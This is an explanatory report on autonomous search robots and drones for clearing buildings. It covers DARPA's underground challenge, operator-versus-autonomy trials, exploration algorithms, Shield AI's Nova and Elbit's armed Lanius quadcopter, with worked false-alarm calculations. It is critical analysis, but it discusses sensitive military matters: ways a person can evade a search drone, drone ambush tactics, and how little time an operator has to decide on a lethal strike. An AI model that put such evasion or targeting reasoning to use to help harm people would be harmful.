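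Small errors matter because of the 5-metre rule. If a robot's position error is 0.5 percent of the distance it has travelled, the error reaches 5 metres after 1 kilometre, which uses up the whole allowance before the robot makes any error in measuring the distance to the object. The CERBERUS robot that went farthest in the final walked 687 metres. At the same rate, its position error would have been 3.4 metres, leaving 1.6 metres for other errors. Errors of direction can be worse. The robots fixed their starting position by reading printed markers on a gate at the entrance, and a mistake of half a degree there would misplace an object 500 metres away by more than 4 metres.

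Drift is less serious in an ordinary house. At the same rate, a drone that flew 100 metres through the rooms would be off by half a metre at the end. The 5-metre allowance, though, is far too generous for a house. It was enough for a rescuer, who could look around on arrival, but an error that large can place an object in the next room or on the floor above. If soldiers relied on that position to fire through a wall or send in an explosive charge, they could kill the wrong people.

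Loop closure can also introduce errors when the software wrongly matches a new place to one the robot has already visited. CERBERUS had a central computer that merged the maps from all its robots and looked for places they had in common. In the final, the entrance to the urban section had so little visual texture that most of the image matches there were wrong, and these errors skewed the merged map. The supervisor used each robot's own map instead. The merged map had refined the positions of only three of the 23 objects that scored.

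### Searching out of radio range

Teams extended their radio networks as far as they could and programmed robots that went out of range to come back and report. Two of the four walking robots that CERBERUS sent into the final could each carry four small radio relays. To drop one, the robot tilted its body and switched off an electromagnet, and the relay slid to the ground. A 135-kilogram wheeled robot carried a reel with 300 metres of fibre-optic cable. The supervisor drove it to the point where the three sections met and parked it there as a communications hub.

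The supervisor gave each robot a time allowance for exploring beyond the relays, between 5 and 13 minutes in the final. The robot explored alone until the time ran out, then walked back into range with its map and finds. A robot without an allowance retraced its steps as soon as it lost contact. Tranzatto and colleagues believe short trips worked well because the supervisor could redirect the robots often. But the return leg could take as long as the exploration, so a robot with a 13-minute allowance might be away for 26 minutes. That delay does no harm if the find is a backpack, but if the robot saw a man with a rifle in its first minute alone, he could have moved long before the soldiers outside heard of him.

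CSIRO Data61's robots shared more information with each other than CERBERUS's did. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains that they exchanged data whenever they met, so one robot could carry another's finds back to the base. Any robot could also finish a passage that another had left unexplored. The robots divided the work through a kind of auction, which gave each task to the robot best placed and equipped for it. CERBERUS robots did not know what the others had seen, and two of them sometimes reported the same object.

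The sharing worked partly because all of CSIRO's machines had similar sensors. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), which describes the third-placed team, MARBLE, says that CSIRO's ground vehicles all used a common sensor module. MARBLE aimed for each robot to be able to operate without human help, so that it could keep searching if it lost radio contact.

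Most teams used several types of robot. In principle, legged machines climb stairs and step over rubble, wheeled ones carry heavy equipment, and flying ones reach shafts and high ledges. In CERBERUS's winning run, the legged robots made all the finds. Each weighed 55 kilograms and could walk for 80 minutes on a battery. The team's small drone weighed 1.5 kilograms and could fly for 10 minutes. CERBERUS launched it with 18 minutes left to inspect the upper part of a cave, but it flew up into the space above the starting area instead, because the team had no way of marking that space as off limits. A safety pilot landed it, and it took no further part. Other drones did better. In *Multi-Robot Multi-Room Exploration with Geometric Cue Extraction and Circular Decomposition*, Kim, Corah and colleagues (2023) credit Team Explorer with the most successful flights of the final, but they built on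 that team's software and so are not a neutral source.

The legged robots also had problems that would not be unusual in a damaged building. In a trial run two days before the final, one caught a foot in a railway track and shut down while straining to pull free. Another could not plan a way down a long staircase because, from the top, the laser scanner on its back could not detect the lower steps. The supervisor had to order it to a point at the bottom.

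### What the supervisor added

A single supervisor can become a bottleneck. CERBERUS had set its carbon dioxide alarm at half the level in DARPA's specification, hoping to notice leaks early. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute.

Robinson and colleagues tested how much a human operator contributes. They first reviewed four one-hour runs from CSIRO's own cave event, in which the robots found 14 of the 44 objects and the operator spotted two more by studying the map. The operator drove robots by hand for only 3.6 percent of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage without an operator.

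The researchers then ran 12 half-hour missions at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane, using three course layouts with 16 hidden objects each. They usually sent in two tracked robots and one legged robot. Two expert operators took part. On each layout, an operator first did a run in which he could steer the robots or change their tasks, then one in which he could only watch them and confirm their finds.

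| Six missions of each kind | Operator could intervene | Operator could not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

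Most of the operators' advantage came from one pair of missions. On the second layout, the robots found 14 objects with an operator's help and only seven without it. A narrow gap beside a chair seems to have caused much of the trouble. One robot got through but stopped on the far side because its software did not generate any task there. The operator thought a short push with the joystick would have been enough. When the robots searched the same layout again without help, they found 14 objects. In the other five pairs, according to the mission logs, they found 76 of 80 objects with help and 72 without. Across all six pairs, the logs add up to 79 objects found without help. The published total is 81, apparently because it includes two objects confirmed after time had run out.

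An operator therefore seems to be most useful when something goes wrong. The robots hardly needed him when a run went well, and in one run on the third layout they found all 16 objects on their own, four minutes faster than the assisted team. In a bad run, he could notice that they had missed a whole branch, or free a robot that was stuck. He could also use knowledge that the robots lacked. One operator noticed an open door late in a run and spent the last five minutes trying to get a robot through it.

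The operators also caused problems. They took longer to review detections while steering, and one said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". Another admitted intervening more on a day when he was in a bad mood. Both men rated missions as more demanding when they could intervene, and after watching the robots work alone they said they would interfere less in future. In an earlier cave run, operators who did not trust the software took over and damaged the robots by rolling them over.

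Twelve missions with two operators are too few to measure the size of the benefit. Both men had already done about 100 runs, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired soldier with a week's training would do. The researchers placed the radio relays in advance, and a safety observer with a stop button followed each robot. The mission without help always came second, with the objects in the same places, so the operator may have confirmed finds faster because he remembered them.

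A person checked the robots' finds in all 12 missions, so the "full robot autonomy" in the study's title does not include confirming what the robots found. The researchers considered this check essential because the robots' detectors raised so many false alarms in unfamiliar places. The study compares missions in which a person steered the robots and checked their finds with missions in which a person only checked the finds.

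### Searching rooms since the competition

Robots in the competition commonly chose their next destination from the frontiers on their maps, the boundaries between seen and unseen space. According to Adeleye, a robot using this method may leave a room half searched because the nearest frontier is in the corridor. Soldiers would then have to treat the room as unsearched.

Kim and colleagues adapted Team Explorer's software so that up to three drones would search a building one room at a time. Each drone flattens its laser map into a floor plan and calculates how far every open point is from the nearest wall. The middle of a doorway is farther from the walls than the points to its left and right, but closer to them than the points just in front of and behind it, so the software treats points with this pattern as likely doors. It then fills each room with circles small enough for the camera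 to see across, and the drone visits their centres. The drones tell one another which circles they have finished, which takes far less data than sending a full map. In real flights the method outperformed the original software by 26.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a drone may still miss parts of a room because its camera does not see all the way round.

A room may therefore still contain something after a robot finishes searching it, and later work on hazardous objects addresses this problem directly. In *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026), a legged robot maps where it has seen hazards, where it has looked closely enough to rule them out, and where it has done neither. How closely it must look depends on the object's size. A view from across a yard may rule out a barrel but not a bottle, so the robot has to go closer before it can mark the spot as safe. It does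 not treat a lack of camera detections alone as evidence that nothing is there.

Over 11 missions the robot inspected an average of 98.7 percent of the ground it could reach, and it worked without operator intervention 97.6 percent of the time. It detected objects as small as 15 centimetres across, but the coverage figure does not measure what share of the hazards it found. Only three of the missions were main trials with fixed settings. In the other eight, the team varied parts of the system to test their effect. All 11 took place outdoors, inside a boundary the team had supplied.

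Other researchers have tried to help robots predict where things are likely to be. In *GET* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, uses a panoramic picture to suggest which direction to search first. A separate program checks the suggestion against a three-dimensional map, because language models are poor at judging space. This method found objects more efficiently than fixed search rules did, but it cannot guarantee that the robot looks everywhere, so the robot eventually switches to visiting the remaining areas one by one. Starting with the most likely place makes sense for finding a lost object but is less suitable for clearing a building, because an enemy who knows the method can hide in an unlikely place.

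By 2026, robots could search large unfamiliar spaces with very little human steering. The evidence is weaker for ordinary buildings, which have glass, stairs and closed doors. None of these tests included an opponent who blocked the robots' way, jammed their radios or shot at them.

### A mannequin is worth the same as a drill

DARPA awarded one point for finding a mannequin, the same as for a drill or a rope. The robot had to detect and locate a human shape or a warm patch, and the supervisor had to confirm the label "survivor". Nobody had to decide whether the figure was armed, wounded or trying to surrender. Of the six steps in building clearance, the competition tested entry, mapping, detection and the simplest part of identification.

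The consequences of a mistake were also different. Robinson and colleagues explain that the detectors could find enough of the objects only by also producing many false alarms. That is sensible when a supervisor can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds and a missed survivor may die. If a robot used the same detector to choose whom to attack, each false alarm could kill someone. The teams also learned at once whether a report was correct, because DARPA's computer had the right answers, but a supervisor looking at a stranger on a screen gets no such confirmation.

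The mannequins also stayed in place, so a correct position remained correct for the whole hour. A person, however, can walk into a room after a robot has marked it as searched. Soldiers usually deal with this by leaving someone to watch the rooms behind them, but the challenge gave robots no points for standing guard.

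## Shield AI's Nova, a drone that searches a building without a pilot

Shield AI, a San Diego company, says special operations troops were already sending its small quadcopter, Nova, into real buildings while DARPA's teams were still competing underground. A soldier launched Nova at the entrance, and it navigated from room to room on its own while mapping the building and sending back video. It carried no weapon. Shield AI has since discontinued Nova, and almost everything known about how well it worked comes from the company.

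### A scout for the doorway

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with the roboticist Andrew Reiter and Tseng's brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging business to the chip maker Qualcomm. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Times Free Press, the idea came from a SEAL training camp in Mississippi. Brandon Tseng was practising a raid on a building when a slug of paint hit him in the face, and his instructor told him he was dead. He had no way of knowing the shot was coming. When he later cleared buildings in Afghanistan, he had no better idea of what was inside.

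In a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Ryan Tseng described the plan for a quadcopter that would be "the first thing through a threshold" and would have to keep working after it lost satellite signals and radio contact (transcript in *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD*, 2025). Investors were reluctant. The founders turned down an early offer of $5 million because it required them to give up military work (Mathews, *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*, 2025).

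Shield AI's first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which was almost as new as the company. According to Atherton, in *Check Out The Pentagon's Likely New Autonomous Drone*, the 2016 contract paid $1 million for a nine-month prototype project on behalf of Naval Special Warfare Command, which oversees the SEALs. A company video from that June showed what seemed to be commercial quadcopters with extra sensors attached. The user pressed one button to make the drone explore and another to call it back.

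Shield AI says Nova has flown on combat missions since 2018. Cushman repeats this claim from a company post, which adds that US and allied special operations forces used the drone. Such units rarely publish what they do, so the lack of detail is no reason to disbelieve the claim, but without more detail outsiders cannot check it.

### Israel, and the end of the product

The company called its improved model Nova 2. The drone's best-known use came after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, but accounts of it differ. The Times Free Press article, citing the company, says Israeli forces used the drone to search for barricaded gunmen and civilian victims in buildings that Hamas had targeted. Brandon Tseng told Struta (2024) that Nova had helped rescue hostages in Israel on 7 and 8 October. Mathews writes, without naming a source, that Israeli forces used the drone that month to explore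 Hamas's tunnels under Gaza.

All three accounts could be true, but none identifies the Israeli unit that flew the drone or gives the number of drones it had. Israeli forces probably used Nova 2, since the company has repeated the claim in public for years and Israel could easily have denied it. It is unknown what the drones found, including whether they found any gunmen or hostages.

Shield AI claims on its *Nova 2* product page that joint US and Israeli forces named the drone the "Most Mission Capable Indoor Drone" in the world. It gives no date, test or list of competitors, and no independent record of this has surfaced. The company also claims that Nova 2 outperforms the best human drone pilots, again without figures. DARPA's competition used a known number of hidden targets, but there is no published trial of that kind for Nova, so nobody can say what share of the people hiding in a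 furnished house it would find.

Mathews calls Nova "now-discontinued" in her December 2025 article but doesn't say when or why production ended, and Shield AI seems never to have explained it publicly. The company most likely stopped making Nova for financial reasons. Ryan Tseng told Mathews that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, so in 2021 the company bought the maker of V-BAT, a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically and sells for about $1 million. By late 2023 V-BAT was its largest source of revenue. Company documents obtained by The New York Times show that Shield AI lost about $100 million from 2019 to 2021, which would have made it hard to keep a product with few buyers. Tseng also told CSIS that quadcopters had always been a first step towards larger aircraft.

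That is a better explanation for why the company put its effort elsewhere than for why Nova ended, which happened some years after the company bought V-BAT. In January 2025 the company was still writing about Nova in the present tense. There is no evidence that poor results indoors contributed to Nova's end, though they could have.

### From a flat map to a solid one

The fullest account of the engineering is *Autonomy for the World* (2025), a case study published by Shield AI and written by a manager who worked on the software. It ends by praising the team, but it also describes many faults.

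Nova 1 had one camera and a laser scanner that measured distances in a single flat plane, producing a floor plan at one height. A table may appear in such a scan as four small dots where the beam hits its legs, and the tabletop may not appear at all, so the drone could crash into it. Nova 2 replaced the scanner with 15 cameras, some of which measured depth as well as colour, and divided space into cubes 5 centimetres across. At that resolution, a flat map of a room 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high has 8,000 squares, while a three-dimensional map has 400,000 cubes.

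The drone used these cameras for SLAM much as the robots in the DARPA competition used their laser scanners, and it also tracked distinctive points in the colour images. Infrared lamps, invisible to the naked eye, let it fly in complete darkness. Where a depth camera returned nothing, software used the colour picture to fill the gap. Another program identified people and "portals" (doors and windows).

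All this needed more computing power than the drone had. Nova 2's computer was ten times as capable as its predecessor's, but it had to process 30 to 40 times as much data. Early versions of the planning software produced only one or two plans every ten seconds. A drone moving at one metre per second would have flown 5 to 10 metres on each plan, more than the length of most rooms. After months of work, much of it spent moving calculations to the graphics processor, the drone could estimate its position and motion 10 times a second, revise its immediate path 20 times a second and revise its overall route twice a second. At one metre per second, it would fly 5 centimetres between revisions of its immediate path.

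Other faults had more to do with the drone's hardware than with the difficulty of buildings. The storage drive's fast memory filled up every 80 to 100 seconds, which froze all the critical software for about a second, long enough for a drone indoors to hit something. Electric currents on board could throw the compass off by more than 20 degrees. In desert heat the computer slowed down, so the engineers had the drone track fewer visual features, which kept it flying but with less information.

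According to Shield AI, two weaknesses remained after all this work. In long tunnels, the cameras' view changed too little as the drone moved forward, and glass produced reflections. The company says it adapted the planning software to deal with both "effectively", but it gives no failure rate before or after. The claim needs more evidence, because the tests by Hopkins and colleagues showed how often a drone can miss a pane of glass. The Times Free Press article reports another problem, which the case study leaves out. Nova 2 sometimes ran into shower curtains because the air from its propellers moved them, which confused its software.

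### Choosing where to look next

Frontier exploration, which the roboticist Brian Yamauchi introduced in 1997, is the oldest widely used method of deciding where a robot should go next, and robots in the DARPA competition commonly used it. The software marks each cell of the map as free, occupied or unknown. A frontier is a boundary between free and unknown cells, such as the one across an open doorway that the robot has seen only from the side. The robot goes to the nearest frontier, scans, updates the map and repeats until it can reach no more frontiers. DIU describes an early Shield AI drone that worked similarly, flying to the unexplored spaces nearest the building's entrance.

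A two-dimensional map of an ordinary flat may have half a dozen frontiers at any moment, most of them at doorways or corners. In three dimensions the boundary becomes a surface, with small pieces under every table and on top of every cupboard. Shield AI says that its two-dimensional frontier method did not scale to three dimensions. Researchers outside the company had met the same difficulty. In *Online 3D Frontier-Based UGV and UAV Exploration Using Direct Point Cloud Visibility*, Williams, Jiang and colleagues call frontier methods powerful and successful but say that complex three-dimensional spaces remain a challenge when a robot has to do the calculations as it explores. They kept the frontiers and developed a new way to calculate them, so dropping frontiers, as Shield AI did, was one option among several.

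Nova 2 used a next-best-view method instead. Its software sampled many possible viewpoints, with a bias towards promising places, estimated how much new information each would provide, and ranked them. Shield AI has not published the formula it used for the ranking. A well-known published rule shows how such a ranking can work. It comes from González-Baños and Latombe, in *Navigation Strategies for Exploring Indoor Environments*, a 2002 paper about a wheeled robot with a flat laser scanner. Their software chose each new position in four steps:

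1. Pick random positions inside the area already known to be free, close to its unexplored edges.
2. Discard any position from which the robot would see too little familiar wall, because it could not line up the next scan with the map.
3. Discard any position that the robot cannot reach without a collision.
4. Score the rest and go to the one with the highest score.

The score of a position is

score = A × exp(−λL)

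where A is the unseen area that might come into view from there, L is the length of the path to it, and λ is a constant that sets how heavily distance counts. Since nobody knows what lies in the unseen area, the software assumes that it contains no walls beyond those already on the map.

Suppose a drone in a corridor can either fly 10 metres to a hall and see 30 square metres of new floor, or fly 2 metres to a bedroom and see 12 square metres.

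| Viewpoint | New area | Distance | Score at λ = 0.2 per metre | Score at λ = 0.05 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 30 m² | 10 m | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| Bedroom | 12 m² | 2 m | 8.0 | 10.9 |

At λ = 0.2, a view loses half its value for every 3.5 metres of travel, and the drone searches the bedroom first. At λ = 0.05, it takes almost 14 metres to lose half, so the drone flies past the bedroom door to the hall. The order changes when λ is about 0.115. The values in the table are only illustrations. González-Baños and Latombe explain that a small λ makes a robot explore quickly and fill in the details later, while a large one makes it finish each area as it goes. They give λ for their own robot as 20 per centimetre, which is probably a misprint, since a one-centimetre detour would then divide a score by nearly 500 million.

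Soldiers about to enter through the corridor would want the drone to check the bedroom first, because anyone in it would be behind them when they reach the hall. The scoring rule has no term for that danger. It counts square metres, so a square metre of empty hall scores the same as one in the bedroom.

The rule can also favor routes through glass. In one of the experiments, the laser passed through a glass door, so the software detected no wall there and classified the gap as the entrance to a large unexplored area. It selected that route until the operator overrode it.

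Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt (2025) raise a more general objection in *Information Gain Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a robot should go where it will learn the most if it will run out of time or battery before it has seen everything. But a robot that has to see everything, however long it takes, will learn the same total amount by any route, so it should travel as short a distance as possible. If it always takes the biggest view, it leaves small corners behind and has to come back for them.

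The researchers compared weightings in simulated floor plans, including a large office. Their rule maximises a constant times the logarithm of the new information, minus the distance. The logarithm of the 2002 formula gives the same ranking when that constant is 1/λ. When the robot had to cover the whole space, no weighting did substantially better than going to the nearest frontier, and preferring small views led to shorter paths than preferring large ones. They got better results with a rule that sends the robot to frontiers that are close to it but far from the rest of the building, such as one in a dead-end room it is passing.

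The study's simulated robot always knew exactly where it was and searched in two dimensions, so the study does not show which method works better in three. It does suggest that ranking views by information is better suited to a quick look than to a complete search. A small drone with a short battery life may only have time for a quick look. The places it leaves for last will then tend to be small and hard to see into, and a person who wants to hide will look for such places.

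### What the soldier receives

DIU says Nova provides a map and a live video stream with a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. The delay doesn't affect the flying because the drone steers itself, and it is tolerable for a soldier watching the video.

Nova 2's controller had more features. It highlighted doors and windows, and the soldier tapped the one he wanted the drone to enter. He could also draw a box around all or part of a building, and the drone would search only inside it. The CERBERUS team could not set such a limit for its drone in the DARPA final. The soldier could switch between ordinary and thermal video. When the software detected a person, it marked the map and the controller vibrated. The three-dimensional map would have been hard to read in a hurry, so the software divided it into floor plans, one for each storey.

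Shield AI also advertised that the drone needed no radio link. It can fly without one, but its video and marks cannot reach anyone until it is back in range. If it does not come back, the soldiers know only that something stopped it. A person could have knocked it down, or it could have hit an obstacle such as a pane of glass.

The company's page illustrates the display with the line "Hostile, Bldg 55, Floor 76, Room 2", but nothing else on the page describes software that can tell a hostile person from a tenant. The listed function is "Person Detection & Localization", so somebody who had looked at the video would have to add the word "hostile". Nova 2 could do the first three of the six steps in building clearance, as long as there was an opening to fly through. The soldier had to work out who the person was and decide whether to call him out, wait, go in or attack. The soldier then had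 to carry out that decision with his own weapons.

### What a "clear" room proves

In The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, Tseng says that Nova would map a building, find threats and "clear the building all by itself". An unarmed drone cannot clear a building as soldiers use the word, because it cannot remove a threat it finds. At most, it can report that it found nobody, and the reliability of that report depends on how often the drone detects people who are present.

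Shield AI has published no detection rate for people, hidden or otherwise, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose soldiers send a drone into 100 houses, with a gunman hiding in 20 of them, and the drone finds a hidden gunman 70 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. It finds 14 gunmen and reports the other 86 houses empty, but six of those houses contain a gunman. An empty report therefore lowers the chance that a house contains a gunman from one in five to about one in 14, which is a large improvement but not enough to justify entering with a lowered rifle. If the drone finds only 40 percent of hidden gunmen, the chance falls to about one in eight.

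A man can hide from a drone like Nova by lying behind a sofa, standing in a wardrobe or pulling a duvet over himself. A thermal camera measures the heat of the surfaces it can see, so it cannot see through a wardrobe door, and ordinary window glass blocks it too. The drone cannot open closed doors, but it can mark them on the map so that a soldier knows nobody has looked behind them.

The floor plan can make a search look more complete than it was. The drone may have seen all of a bedroom's carpet but nothing under the bed, and the plan shows both as part of the same white rectangle. Mapping software also needs a rule for when to stop. The robot that González-Baños and Latombe built treated its map as finished once every remaining gap was shorter than a set length. This is sensible for mapping an office, but if the set length is greater than the width of a man's shoulders, the search could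 miss a man standing behind a gap. Shield AI does not describe any record like SAFARI's of which places the robot had examined closely enough to rule out a hazard.

Moving people are also difficult to map because mapping software generally treats movement as an error. When González-Baños and Latombe's program merged its scans, anything that had moved between scans disappeared from the map. The two researchers considered this an advantage, and it is one for mapping walls. Nova 2 had a separate program that detected people and marked where the camera saw them, but two minutes later a person may be on another floor.

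Roboticists study the search for a moving person as a separate problem, called pursuit-evasion. The searcher has to cover the building in an order that keeps the person from slipping back into a part already checked. In some buildings a single searcher cannot guarantee this. If a kitchen, a hall and a living room connect in a ring, a man who hears the drone coming can keep ahead of it, and it may pass through all three rooms without seeing him. A soldier watching one of the doorways while the drone goes round would catch him.

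## Elbit's Lanius, a search drone that carries a warhead

Nova could show soldiers that a man was in a house, but they had to use their own weapons against him. In November 2022 the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems unveiled Lanius, a small quadcopter that also searches buildings but carries an explosive charge. Elbit classes it as a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches or waits for a target and then attacks it, usually destroying itself. Most public information about Lanius comes from Elbit's datasheets and a promotional video.

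### A racing drone with a small charge

Elbit Systems' 2022 datasheet, *LANIUS*, gives a maximum take-off weight of 1.25 kilograms, a payload of 150 grams and a flight time of seven minutes. The drone has the frame and motors of a racing quadcopter and can reach 20 metres per second outdoors. It measures 29 centimetres on each side, about as wide as a large dinner plate, although Yaron (2022) called it palm-sized in Haaretz.

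The battery holds about 27 watt-hours. If the drone drains it in seven minutes, it draws an average of about 230 watts, and the rotors probably use nearly all of that power. Elbit addresses the short flight time with a larger drone that carries three Lanius to the building and releases them there. A soldier can also take one out of a backpack and launch it by hand.

An onboard computer can then handle take-off, navigation and scouting without help from the user. According to Lappin's *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*, the software uses SLAM to build a three-dimensional map from the camera images and looks for doors and windows that the drone can fly through. These claims are plausible, because Nova already did something similar and, as Yaron points out, researchers in Zurich had published many articles on teaching drones to fly acrobatically through complex spaces. But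 Elbit has published no figures for how often Lanius hits a pane of glass or loses track of its position.

The company has also said very little about the warhead, except that it can be lethal or non-lethal. Yaron compares it with an Israeli army hand grenade, which contains about 160 grams of explosive, and concludes that Lanius is probably most lethal at short range and in enclosed spaces. The comparison may overstate Lanius's power, because the grenade figure excludes the metal casing, while Lanius's 150 grams presumably includes any casing. The Dallas police used about three times that weight in explosive alone. Elbit lists "low collateral damage" as an advantage. A small charge is certainly safer for the neighbours than a tank shell, but it may still kill someone next to the gunman.

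Soldiers can fly Lanius alone from a handheld unit or in a group through Legion-X, Elbit's system for controlling many unmanned machines at once. *These Israeli Urban Battlefield Assassin Drones Are Nightmare Fuel* (Helfrich, 2022) suggests using one drone to map an industrial complex while another attacks a sniper. The mapping drone could also attack any threat it found. Lappin describes Legion-X as working with minimal human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with a person approving every attack. Gas alarms alone overwhelmed a supervisor in DARPA's final, and an operator with several Lanius would have to judge whether people were threats.

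### The drone behind the door

Elbit posted its video on YouTube on 10 November 2022 (Benson, 2022, *Elbit Systems Shows Off Micro-Suicide Drone*). In it, soldiers come under fire in a town and send in the drones, which fly through rooms and up stairways and send back pictures. One drone explodes behind a gunman shooting from a window. Another comes to a closed door, lands and waits. When somebody walks through, it rushes at him and explodes. Common Dreams' *Probe Documents Israeli Use of AI-Equipped 'Small Killer Drones' Against Civilians* quotes the video's term for this, an "ad hoc lethal ambush".

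The film is an advertisement. It shows what Elbit expects customers to want, but it does not prove that Lanius can do any of this in a real house. The man at the window is an easy case because he is firing, and the soldiers could have identified him without software. Identifying a threat is harder at the closed door, where nobody knows who will come out.

If the drone sits six metres from the door and covers the distance at an average of six metres per second, the operator has one second to see the person, look at his hands and call off the attack. Video delay takes up part of that second. People also come through doors to surrender, to escape the shooting, to look for a child, or because an army has called all the occupants out of the building, as Hooker recommended.

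Whether Lanius is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition depends on when the operator approves the attack. If he waits until he has seen the person, he is in the loop, and the drone can hold still while he looks. If he approves the ambush beforehand and the drone attacks anyone who matches its description of a target, Lanius meets the definition, because he does not know whom it will kill. Elbit says a person must approve attack missions but has not said publicly whether the operator must approve each person attacked.

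Landing also lets the drone operate beyond its seven-minute flight limit, because it does not have to power its rotors on the floor. Elbit does not say how long the drone can wait, but it is probably much longer than the flight time. An operator could use the landed drone as a sentry, as the Dallas police first did with their robot, and decide whether to attack only after someone appears.

### Less time between seeing and killing

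When an unarmed drone finds a man holding a long object in a bedroom, soldiers need time to act on what they have seen. In that time, he may put the object down, or a child may walk into the camera's view. Lanius can attack within seconds of finding him, which leaves less time for either to happen.

Arming the search drone helps the army because a gunman may have moved by the time soldiers reach the room, and they risk their lives getting there. In principle, an operator outside can also take longer to decide whether to attack than a soldier in the doorway could.

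But the drone's battery is running down. If the drone takes one minute to reach the house and three minutes to find the man, it has three minutes left, and the operator must keep perhaps one to bring it back. That leaves him two minutes to decide. The Dallas negotiator talked with Micah Johnson for about two hours. As time runs out, the operator may feel that he has to use the drone or lose it, and that a gunman will get away if he does nothing.

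The operator can instead land the drone and keep watching, or send a second one to take over. The arming device is supposed to let him switch the charge back to safe so he can recover the drone if he decides not to attack. It is reasonable to infer from the flight time that a low battery puts pressure on Lanius operators to attack, but nobody has published a study of whether it does.

An attack also destroys the drone's camera. Unless another drone is watching, the operator's last picture comes from just before the explosion, so he cannot see whether he has killed the gunman, wounded him or hit someone else. Soldiers who enter afterwards still have to treat the room as dangerous.

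### A person, a weapon and an enemy

Elbit claims in its datasheet that Lanius can identify "combatants and non-combatants" among the people in a building. Lappin reports the claim as an ability to identify hostile humans, while Yaron describes a system designed to distinguish armed people who pose a threat from people who do not. These are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

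Finding a person is the easiest task. The software looks for a human shape, so it misses people who are hidden and can mistake a coat on a hook for a man. Soldiers can check the result by looking at the picture.

Finding a weapon is harder. A rifle seen end-on looks like a small dark circle, and its owner's arm may cover half of it. From across a dim room, it may fill only a few dozen pixels and be hard to tell from a broom handle or a crutch. The software gives each object a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more rifles but also causes more false alerts from objects like brooms.

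Whether someone is a combatant depends on what group he belongs to or what he is doing, and a camera often can't show either. Even a perfect weapon detector would misidentify some people, because a householder may keep a gun and an enemy fighter may have left his rifle in the next room. Helfrich gives the example of a hostage rescue, where the operator would have to tell the captors from their prisoners, and says it is unclear how reliable Lanius would be.

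To support its claim, Elbit would need to publish at least the share of fighters the software flags and the share of other people it flags by mistake. It would have to measure both in cluttered, badly lit rooms, with people who crouch, run, carry tools and raise their hands. It has published neither figure. Yaron warns that recognition systems of this kind can make critical errors, which in a targeted killing "may end in disaster".

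Elbit may have become more cautious. Its undated page for a newer version, the *LANIUS-X*, still says that the drone can detect and classify possible threats, but it omits the earlier claims about combatants and about mapping buildings autonomously. The page describes an FPV drone, which a person flies using live video from its camera, and lists goggles and a tablet. Perhaps customers preferred a drone they could fly themselves, or perhaps Elbit just shortened the description. Elbit also promises that any soldier can learn to use the drone in "zero learning time". Soldiers may need almost no time to learn the controls, but they would still have to learn how to judge who is a lawful target.

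### One hundred houses

A detector with error rates that seem low can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when gunmen are rare. In an invented example, soldiers search 100 houses that contain 10 gunmen, all enemy fighters, and 400 unarmed people. The detector flags 95 percent of the gunmen and 5 percent of the unarmed people.

| | People | After one check | After a second, independent check |
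|---|---|---|---|
| Gunmen flagged | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Unarmed people flagged | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | | 68% | 10% |

The single check produces 29.5 alerts on average, and 20 of them are for unarmed people. If the drones attacked on every alert, they would attack about two unarmed people for each gunman.

Before the search, there is one gunman for every 40 unarmed people. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a gunman as an unarmed person (95 divided by 5), so the odds that a flagged person is a gunman are 19 to 40. A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 40, so nine in ten people flagged by both checks are gunmen. Requiring both checks also means missing about one gunman in ten, up from one in 20 with a single check.

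That multiplication works only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, which isn't true of two images from one camera. A curtain rod that looks like a rifle in poor light will look like one in the next frame too, because the angle, light, lens and software are almost the same. Suppose the second image again flags 80 percent of the 20 unarmed people and 99 percent of the gunmen already flagged. That leaves 16 false alerts and 9.4 correct ones, so 63 percent are wrong and the second image has helped very little. A different program checking the same image would help somewhat more, but not much if its makers trained it on similar images.

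A check from another source is more useful because it tends to fail for different reasons, though it isn't perfectly independent either. A second drone could look from the other side of the room, where the rod is easy to recognise. A thermal camera might show a barrel that is hot from firing. Soldiers could ask a neighbour about who lives there, or call to the man and see what he does.

The 5 percent figure is also hard to apply to video. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alert, an unarmed person would have a 64 percent chance of setting off at least one in 20 frames. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. A buyer needs to know the error rate for a whole encounter with a person, which a figure for single images doesn't provide.

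For only one in 100 alerts to be wrong with a single check, the detector could flag no more than about one in 4,200 unarmed people. Confirming that rate would take a test on more than 12,000 unarmed people with no false alerts.

The result also depends on where the soldiers use the drone. If they have just taken fire from a house with one gunman and four unarmed people inside, the same detector would be right in 83 percent of its alerts, and about one alert in six would point at an unarmed person. In Elbit's window scene, an alert is more likely to be right. Lanius is therefore much easier to defend as a weapon against a gunman whom soldiers have already located than as a machine for finding gunmen in a residential street.

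### What the operator approves

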